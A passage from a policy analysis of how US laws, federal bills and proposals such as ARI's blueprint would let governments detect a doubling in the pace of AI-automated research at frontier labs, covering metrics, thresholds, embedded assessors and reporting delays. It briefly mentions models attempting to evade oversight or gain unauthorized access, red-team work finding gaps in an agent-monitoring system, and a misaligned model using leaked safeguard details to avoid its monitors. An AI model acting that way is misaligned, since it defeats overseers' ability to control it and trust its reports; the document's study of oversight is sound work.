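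- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government and send summaries about internal use.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. It must hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously.

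The second tier would include many companies too small for California's revenue test of $500 million a year. But a laboratory that sold nothing would not have to send summaries, however much it spent, because the requirement would cover only companies that met both the revenue and spending tests.

The summaries, which cover catastrophic risks from internal use, would go confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts. The Under Secretary would have to review each one, which California doesn't require of Cal OES.

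Incident reports are due within 72 hours. The list of incidents is similar to California's, but theft of a model's weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would very likely have been reportable.

Neither definition includes automated research. The bill defines catastrophic risk almost the same way California does, but adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help someone build. So under the bill, as in California and New York, the hypothetical developer would have no incident to report and wide discretion over what to include in its summaries.

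Licensed verifiers are the most likely to tell the government about the doubling. They may see unredacted records and talk to staff, and they must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. Their job is to judge how well the company manages catastrophic risk, which doesn't explicitly include the pace of research. But they would have a reason of their own to ask about it. To get a licence, they must explain how their methods will keep up with changes in how companies develop frontier models, and they can lose it if those methods become obsolete. If a verifier missed a doubling in the pace of research, its tests might be out of date within months.

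### A blueprint based on company filings

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published the most complete scheme, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would apply to any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would cover a laboratory that met both thresholds even if the laboratory had no revenue.

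ARI treats automated research as one of five risks that every safety framework must address, alongside weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Each framework would have to set thresholds and state when the company will notify federal authorities. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks, so a company could not quietly weaken its threshold below them.

Automated research is also the only one of the five with its own reporting system. ARI gives three reasons. First, faster research could speed up every other danger and move faster than the government updates its standards. Second, people oversee less of the research as automation grows, so a reporting system becomes harder to set up the longer the government waits. Third, the companies hold the evidence about whether automated research will keep accelerating or stall, and they have commercial reasons to keep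 it private.

ARI's proposal is modeled on the reporting system for publicly traded companies in the United States. These companies file a long report each quarter, called a 10-Q, and a short one, called an 8-K, usually within four business days of certain important events. AI developers would similarly file confidential disclosures about automated research every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change.

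The quarterly filing would cover four broad categories of research activity. For each, the main figure would be the share of computing power the company gave to autonomous work. ARI prefers measures like this because an auditor can check them against records. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work was worth, but only as a supplement.

Companies would also have to report how much of the AI's work people still check, for example as the share of autonomous outputs that a person has examined. Since a quick glance could count as an examination, ARI adds a test of meaningful oversight. People must be able to step in before the company uses the AI's work, and must actually do so. They need enough time to assess each action properly, and enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe. The company's review procedures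 must keep people in real control of decisions.

Suppose a company reported that autonomous work used 10% of its research computing power in the spring and 35% in the summer, while the share of outputs that people examined fell from 60% to 15%. An official could see from these four numbers that the company was handing its research over to AI faster than it could supervise the work. None of the state laws requires companies to report any of these numbers.

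The scheme is weaker at detecting faster progress. In the hypothetical case, the pace of progress has doubled, but the share of computing power given to autonomous work might not have changed. The developer's agents could have been using 40% of it both before and after the new model arrived, but choosing better experiments afterward. The company might then argue that automation had not materially changed. It would probably lose that argument, because ARI also describes the extra filing as covering "material R&D automation gains", and a model that doubles the company's pace seems to be such a gain. ARI leaves details such as subcategories and measurement rules to later regulations, which could also add the pace of progress to the required figures.

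If the doubling counts as a material change, the notice would be due between day 4 and day 6, depending on the day of the week and assuming no public holidays. If it doesn't, the government would have to wait for the next quarterly filing, and might not recognise the doubling even then.

Companies could correct honest mistakes in their filings without penalty, and they could not be penalized on the basis of a truthful disclosure alone. The public would see an annual report combining information from all the companies, and summaries of only one category, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight. The blueprint would also give the government emergency powers over dangerous models.

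### What the companies have proposed

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also each published a plan for federal legislation. For automated research, any federal plan should be judged by whether it sets one trigger for every developer, because the companies' own triggers differ so much. If a law let each developer apply its own framework, an official who received a notice from Anthropic and nothing from OpenAI could conclude that Anthropic was ahead, when the two companies had only defined the trigger differently.

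### How heavy is the burden?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think it can reduce serious risks without much red tape. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, calls it the most promising proposal so far because it relies on licensed verifiers and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon become outdated. The sponsors also stress that the requirements grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

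*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. A duty to report automated research could meet that standard, because it would affect only a few very rich companies and would not stop them from doing anything. Measuring the share of computing power that autonomous agents use should also be fairly cheap, since a company that spends billions on computing presumably tracks what it runs.

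The burden on the government could be a bigger problem. H.R. 9477 would require a report whenever a model appeared to be trying to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access, unless this happened only in a test designed to provoke it. If every developer had as many such incidents as OpenAI has acknowledged, a notice about the pace of research could go unread among the other reports. A separate filing for automated research, as ARI proposes, would be easier to find.

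### Should federal law replace state law?

Whether to override state AI laws has been the most divisive question about the Obernolte–Trahan proposals. The June draft would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours.

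The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

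The sponsors argue that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of state rules. The three states' reporting rules are so similar that this patchwork is not very complicated yet. A single federal office would still have an advantage, since it would receive every developer's summaries directly.

Critics think Congress would take working tools from the states in exchange for promises. One critic, in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, objected that the June draft relied on federal systems for testing and oversight that "do not yet exist". The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the draft, published surveys in which 56% of people in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening their states' AI laws. The surveys are weak evidence of what voters would think of the actual bill, because they come from an advocacy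 group and were worded in terms of weakening state laws.

Neither side would lose much on automated research today, because the state laws reveal so little about it. The larger loss would come later, because the FRONTIER Act would very likely block any rule from New York's new office on reporting the pace of research, and would put nothing similar in its place. Such a rule is probably the quickest way for any American government to get a regular measure of that pace.

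ARI suggests a compromise in which complying with the federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. A developer would then file one report where the rules matched. States could still add requirements, so New York could require figures that the federal rule did not.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June. H.R. 9477 has no recorded step after its introduction on 25 June. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

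The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats did well in November's midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. In September, however, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Londono points out that any bill must survive his veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

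## What should a report measure, and who can check it?

Most of the laws and bills leave the contents of a report to the company or to later regulations, so the hypothetical developer could file an honest report without revealing the doubling. Noam Kolt and colleagues argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers should share safety-critical information with governments, other companies and civil society. More recent proposals deal with automated research directly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe 14 measures and recommend using several together, because each one can mislead on its own.

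### Benchmark scores on research tasks

A developer can test its models on tasks taken from AI research, such as reproducing a published result or speeding up a training run. Scores on these tests are the easiest signal to collect, and companies already publish many of them. A rising score is an early sign that AI could take over more of the research, but it doesn't show whether the company lets the model do that work or whether doing so speeds up the research.

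Scores can be too high if the answers have leaked into a model's training data. Most of the tests cover software engineering, so they are poor measures of whether a model can choose a good idea to pursue. A test also stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's hacking tests. Results can also depend heavily on choices the tester makes in the analysis, as they did when METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its suite of software tasks in June.

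A more informative experiment gives the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did best, people would no longer be adding much. But the experiment needs skilled researchers as subjects, and their skill varies between studies, which makes a trend hard to see.

### The share of work that AI does

AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues in their paper on an intelligence explosion, yet Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August. Both figures are shares of work done by AI, so a law that required companies to report "the share" without defining it would let each one choose the figure it liked best.

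The share of code written by AI also can't rise above 100%, so a company whose AI already writes most of its code could double its pace again with hardly any change in that share.

Surveys of staff can cover kinds of work that are hard to count, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. They may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI has taken it over. How researchers spend their time is better evidence. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI-written code would be a strong sign of automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking this with software that sorts the activity on a researcher's screen into categories, though many employees would object to that.

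The same paper stresses the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI's work needs and how much it gets. One way to track this gap is to randomly sample AI's output and count the faults that people missed. If these faults became more common while AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions, such as when to start a training run, a regulator would have reason to worry even if the pace of research had not changed.

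### Computing power and money

IFP would like companies to compare the computing power they use for experiments designed by AI with what they use for experiments designed by people. Outsiders can check this figure more easily than a survey, because computers keep logs of what they run. A related measure is the share of a company's research budget spent on computing power rather than salaries. This share tends to rise as AI replaces staff.

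Spending on computing power can rise even if people still do all the research, for example when a company opens a new data centre. It is also often unclear whether a person or an AI agent designed an experiment. Suppose a researcher asks whether a new training method works, and an agent then picks the size of the model, writes the code and decides what to compare the method with. One company could reasonably count that experiment as designed by a person, and another could count it as designed by AI.

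These figures would also help to show whether a speed-up is likely to continue. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues explain that this depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Once AI does all the research, each advance adds to the supply of AI labour but makes the next advance harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the added labour outweighs the added difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. To improve these estimates, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run the AI that does the work, which only the companies know at present.

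### The gap between internal and public models

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up research, since competitors could use them too. If so, the gap between internal and public models will widen, and officials who test only public models will know less about the models companies have internally.

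But the gap is a poor measure of pace. A company might hold a model back for safety reasons while its research goes no faster than before. Or the hypothetical developer might release its new model a few weeks after day 0, which would close the gap even though its pace had doubled. The length of the gap can also mislead, because a six-week delay at double the old pace contains what used to be twelve weeks' worth of progress.

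### The measured rate of progress

The most direct signal is how fast the models are improving. One way to measure this is to track how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed test score. If it needs half as much as a year ago, its methods have become twice as efficient. Another is to compare the results of successive models on the same tests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, which measures how well they predict text.

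The rate of progress doesn't show what caused it. Some improvements in method increase efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one about 30 times larger. A company that only trained bigger models could therefore seem to have made many discoveries in a short time. This is one reason Anthropic's doubling test also involves judging whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the speed-up.

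### How long could a doubling go unnoticed?

Even a direct measure takes time to reveal a change, because every reading contains some error. Suppose an official receives one reading of the developer's best internal model every two months. We can measure capability in months of progress at the old pace, so that a normal year adds twelve. The example makes these assumptions:

- The official knows the old trend exactly.
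- The pace doubles all at once, just after a reading, and stays doubled.
- Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of three months of progress, so about two-thirds of readings fall within three months of the true value. The errors follow a bell curve and are independent of one another.
- The official raises the alarm if a reading is more than six months (two standard deviations) above the old trend. If the pace had not changed, about 2.3% of readings would do this by chance.

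Two months after the doubling, the developer has made four months of progress, so its true capability is two months above the old trend. The first reading will raise the alarm only if its error adds at least another four months, which has a 9% chance of happening. The true difference grows by two months with each later reading.

| Reading | Months since the doubling | Months of progress made, at the old pace | Chance that the official has noticed |
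|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 66% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 91% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 99% |

The official needs four readings to have a 90% chance of noticing. By then the developer has made sixteen months of progress in eight.

Making the readings more accurate would help more than taking them more often. If the error were half as large, and the official lowered the alarm level to match, three readings would be enough. Taking a reading every month with the original error would save only about a month and would double the number of false alarms. If the error were twice as large, the official would need seven readings, or fourteen months.

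The error size here is only illustrative, but the wide range of METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up suggests that real errors are not small. In practice, an official would also have to estimate the old trend from earlier noisy readings, and the pace might rise gradually. Both would add to the delay. Combining all the readings in one statistical test would reduce false alarms but would not give an answer much sooner.

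That is a strong reason to ask for the other signals too, because a company can tell without statistics if it gave, say, a third of its computing power to autonomous agents last month.

### What the proposals would ask for

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the information into four categories: what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and who governs their use. They would like to know, for example, whether models usually work for seconds, hours or days without human direction. To limit the burden on companies, they pick out four questions to answer first:

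1. Which worrying kinds of behaviour does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is useful for automated research, because a falling proportion would show that people were giving up control over how the company builds its next model. But the hypothetical developer could answer all four questions truthfully without mentioning that its pace had doubled.

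Delaney and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes a single report that would meet requirements in California, New York and the EU. The report would cover two threats, AI that misbehaves on its own and insiders who misuse or steal a model, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each. Automated research comes under the AI's means. A company would report its models' scores on research tasks and measures of how much the models contribute to real research. Governments need a leading indicator of faster progress, and the guide describes these figures as one. But the two threats don't include a company whose managers gain a destabilizing lead by using an obedient model exactly as they intended.

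The two groups also differ on timing. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. Delaney and colleagues want a new report when a more capable or riskier model arrives, and when changes undermine the company's earlier argument that its models are safe to use. A fixed schedule seems better for automated research. If the hypothetical developer had argued that its models are safe because they follow instructions and monitors watch them, doubling the pace of research might not undermine that argument, and so might not trigger a new report.

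*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting and suggests starting with four measures: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power. The paper also suggests that governments could combine figures across the industry. That would protect trade secrets, but an industry average would hide one developer's destabilizing lead. If one developer doubled its pace and four others stayed the same, average progress would rise by only 20%.

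IFP names five categories of information:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them;
- AI's ability to do research tasks;
- how far each company has automated its own research, including how fast its models are improving;
- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred;
- the documents in which companies describe how they want their models to behave.

IFP wants companies to share information in all five areas, mostly in public. But it recommends laws only for risk management, such as incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents on model behaviour. Reporting the pace of a company's research would stay voluntary. IFP argues that sharing is safe because most leading companies in the US and China already understand the general science, and that the public interest in company figures outweighs commercial concerns. If that is right, it also supports requiring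 companies to report the figures, at least in confidence. The developer with the most to report has the strongest commercial reason to withhold it. Chan and colleagues therefore ask policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reports to governments and auditors that would include the pace of progress.

### Where should the line be?

A threshold notice needs a defined threshold as well as a measure. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a workshop of 20 experts. Its authors work at institutions in several countries, including Chinese universities, so they had to find wording that people on both sides of the US–China rivalry could accept.

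A developer reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company will switch off its agents for a month to find out, but its managers could estimate the answer.

AI agents reach Threshold Two if they could quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They would have to do it with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or to cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths.

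If AI caused the doubling, the hypothetical developer has very likely passed Threshold One, since doubling overall progress takes far more than a doubling of research labour. It may be nowhere near Threshold Two, because it still employs a large expert staff and its models may not be heading for anything catastrophic within a year. Clymer and colleagues want developers to have arrangements in place by Threshold Two to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research. The government would therefore hear about a danger created by the faster research, not about the faster research itself. They also describe both thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, so a legislator who copied them into a statute would be using them for a different purpose. Threshold One would be the better trigger for a notice about automated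 research, because a company passes it earlier and doesn't have to predict a catastrophe.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, instead tries to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and considers which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Such a line has a practical advantage because an inspector can see how a company has set up its agents today, whereas Threshold Two depends on a forecast. But a rule based only on configuration would miss the change if the hypothetical developer had simply replaced one model with a better one.

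### Government examiners

A government could send its own staff to check a report. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside the leading AI companies, where they would learn about major research projects and internal deployment. It recommends that CAISI have 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year, and says managing a response to automated research would probably take much more.

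Examiners with legal powers could see whatever the law allowed, and they could keep asking questions after a company no longer wanted to answer. They could also share trade secrets with other officials without publishing them. No US law gives anyone this role for automated AI research. CAISI and its British counterpart have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, using versions the companies don't release, and found serious weaknesses. This is good evidence that government testers can be useful, but the companies chose what to give them, and the tests did not cover the pace of research.

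### Employees

Employees see things that an examiner might not think to ask for, such as an internal chart that managers left out of a report. But SB 53 mainly protects safety staff, so other employees may not be able to reveal these things safely. According to IFP, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would cover dangers to national security. That category fits a destabilizing lead better than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does, but an employee would still have to decide that faster research was a danger and risk their career on that judgement.

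Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could interview or survey technical staff at AI companies. A researcher who would never accuse her employer of anything might still answer a routine question about how much faster her team works than it did a few months earlier. If the answers differed greatly from the company's report, officials would know which parts of the report to investigate.

### Assessors with inside access

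Some outsiders already work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The first was in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. After the attack on Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

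In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic says it has started to give a team from METR, an independent evaluator, employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

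This is much more than METR had earlier in the year. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's staff worked from documents: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer in that position can find a weak argument but is unlikely to find a record that the company didn't mention.

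OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes it as valuable work by credible groups, which OpenAI allowed without being forced to.

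For automated research, the most important limit is what the assessors study. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI describes the whole programme as a check on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If OpenAI were the hypothetical developer, assessors could finish all of this work without asking whether research was going twice as fast. The best example so far of an outside check on the pace of research is METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic.

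Even there, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. A government would want to know both what an assessor was allowed to see and what it was free to report. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. With that right, an assessor who can't publish a finding can at least tell readers what kind of evidence is missing. METR had less freedom with its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

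None of the published terms requires an assessor to tell a government anything. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least every quarter, with a note on whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Serious problems would go first to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and to a government only if neither dealt with them. That order makes sense for a security flaw the company can fix, but it works badly for a doubling in the pace of research, because the company's senior staff and board would probably regard that as good news.

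The assessors' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Building a business of that size gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The announcement also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for paying them.

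### Not measuring, and redefining

A company that doesn't want to cross a threshold can avoid taking the measurement. Under SB 53, for example, a developer that never assesses the risks of a doubled pace has no assessment to summarise. This may not be bad faith, since staff may be busy and have little career incentive to find a new legal duty. In their paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues note METR's warning that pressure to publish can discourage companies from examining themselves closely.

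A company that does measure can change what it counts. It could move its baseline to a recent year in which AI was already helping, which would make the same progress look like a smaller speed-up. It could label a task as collaboration because a person clicked a button at the end, or an experiment as human-designed because a person wrote the first sentence of the instructions. Each change might be defensible, and an outsider who saw only the final percentage would not know about it.

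Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published framework leaves a written record that regulators can later use against them. That is too optimistic for automated research. The record contains only what the company chose to write down, so if a company never measured the pace of its research, regulators would find no claim about it to dispute.

Several design choices would make evasion harder:

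- The law can require particular figures on particular dates, and treat "we did not measure this" as a reportable answer. The official would then know about the gap.
- The government can define the terms. A company that wants to change its method would have to report the old and new figures side by side for a year.
- The company can be required to keep the underlying records, such as logs of computing use, so that an examiner can recalculate the figures.
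- If a company can't show that it is below the threshold, the law can treat it as having crossed. Anthropic's policy once had a rule like this for its own safeguards. It gives a company a reason to measure, because ignorance no longer helps.
- The same outsiders can examine several companies. In the spring of 2026, METR examined the strongest internal models of four rivals (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for a single risk report, which shows that competitors will accept a common assessor.

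Combining signals also makes evasion harder. A company can quickly redefine "led by AI", but to hide a doubled pace it would have to falsify its logs, payroll and test results together. The presumption is the toughest of these designs, but it would also produce the most unnecessary notices.

### False alarms, trade secrets and leaks

In the example above, a developer whose pace had not changed would still trigger the alarm by chance in about 13% of years. With five developers, there would be an even chance of at least one false alarm each year. The official could raise the alarm level to nine months above the old trend, which would cut that chance to about 4%. But the official would then need six readings over twelve months, instead of four readings, to have a 90% chance of catching a real doubling. An alarm should therefore lead first to questions. A phone call and a request for the computing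 logs would settle many cases, and if the alarm were false, a week of answering questions would be a tolerable burden on the company.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because the most informative figures are also the most sensitive. A sudden change in how a company uses its computing power could reveal a new training run months before its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting simplified or relative figures in public and sending details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A company can tell officials that its pace has doubled without revealing the method behind it. Anthropic has already published its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, without explaining how they used it.

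Assessors who work in the office will overhear things unrelated to their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests seating them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they join a competitor. But an assessor who may enter only certain rooms is less likely to come across unexpected problems, and finding those is one of the main reasons for having someone inside.

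A report meant to help a government manage a destabilizing lead and prevent a race could start one if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues warn that if competitors saw a company suddenly shift computing power to internal research, they might speed up their own automation in response. Leaked details of safeguards carry a separate risk, since a hostile state could use them to steal a model, and a misaligned model that read them could learn how to avoid its monitors.

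These dangers grow with the amount of detail and the number of readers, which is a good reason to send a short confidential report to one well-protected office. The report would give the pace of progress, the share of computing power that agents use, and the proportion of their work that people check. The logs and experimental results could stay at the company, where examiners would inspect them.

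## Would a notice arrive in time?

A developer's models keep improving before a notice arrives, so even a short deadline can allow a lot of progress. If research goes twice as fast as before, most of the deadlines in the laws and bills do little harm. The longer delays come before the company decides to report and after the government receives the report. If research goes ten times as fast, a quarterly report could miss progress that would take two and a half years at today's rate.

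The time between a speed-up and a government's response has four parts:

1. noticing that the pace has changed;
2. deciding that the change counts under the law or the company's policy;
3. sending the report;
4. the government's own reaction.

Legal deadlines mostly limit the time for sending. Anthropic's record over the past year suggests that noticing and deciding can take much longer.

### A year at Anthropic

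*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half. Anthropic declared its threshold crossed on 10 November 2026, about a year after the faster trend began. That gap overstates the delay, because METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in the speedup in late 2025.

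Even so, few people recognised the change while it was happening. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. The evidence also grew stronger as new models arrived. Anthropic's earlier published estimate was about 1.7, while METR's estimate, which included newer internal models, was 1.9.

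Anthropic was also slow to decide whether it had crossed the threshold. In the private version of its August risk report, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. On 2 November the company was still evaluating the data and had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. It made its determination eight days later.

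Zinner notes that Anthropic did not base that determination on what it had observed from current models, so a law that counted only what existing models had done would have produced no notice on 10 November.

Small choices about evidence can also delay a decision. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it. A company that watches only for full automation may not check whether its research pace has doubled.

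### Legal deadlines measured in progress

The table shows how long the progress made in each of four reporting intervals would have taken at the pace before the speed-up. The intervals are New York's 72 hours, the seven days in H.R. 9477, California's 15 days and the usual three months between summaries.

| Time before the report arrives | Progress if research goes twice as fast | Progress if research goes ten times as fast |
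|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 6 days | about 1 month |
| 7 days | 2 weeks | about 10 weeks |
| 15 days | about 1 month | about 5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | about 2½ years |

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress in effective computing power, as Anthropic does in its example of a doubled rate. Danger doesn't always grow at the same rate as this measure. A company might spend half a year making its models cheaper to run, and the models might then gain a dangerous hacking skill in a week.

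In the hypothetical case, research goes twice as fast. If H.R. 9477 were law and covered the doubling, the government would hear by day 7, after two weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. If the developer instead mentioned the doubling in a summary on day 90, the government would hear after six months' worth. The difference between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days is only 24 days of progress, so legislators who want earlier warning of a doubling would gain little by arguing over that difference. At ten times the old pace, it would be four months of progress.

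All these figures count from day 0, when the developer already knows about the doubling. If the doubling began four months earlier, the developer had made eight months' worth of progress at the old pace before any deadline started to run.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The best-documented estimate of a tenfold speed-up is in the paper by Chan and colleagues on an intelligence explosion. They first estimate how many researchers' worth of work AI could do. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. On one benchmark, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good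 as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

The authors then calculate how quickly such a workforce would speed up its own work:

- They use two averages from historical data on three subfields of AI. One, 1.40, describes how strongly progress responds to extra research labour. The other, 1.01, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
- The difference is 0.39. Each time the quality of the software doubles, the rate of progress therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
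- The rate has to rise tenfold, which takes about 8.5 doublings in quality.
- The first doubling takes about 4.5 months, the recent pace from software improvements alone. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Under the same formula, the pace would double after about nine and a half months, again in just under five more, and again in about another two and a half. A government notified the moment the pace first doubled would have about seven and a half months before the pace reached ten times its original level.

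This calculation depends on strong assumptions. It starts when AI does all the research, which was not true at Anthropic in 2026, and it ignores any shortage of computing power or data. The historical averages are also very uncertain, partly because the data measure research labour by counting the people who published papers. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for the returns to research effort extends below 1, so progress might slow down instead. Economists have tested formulas of this kind only on growth of a few per cent a year. Taken literally, this one produces infinite progress after about 19 months, so it is more useful for showing how warning time could shrink than for predicting a date.

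### Other forecasts

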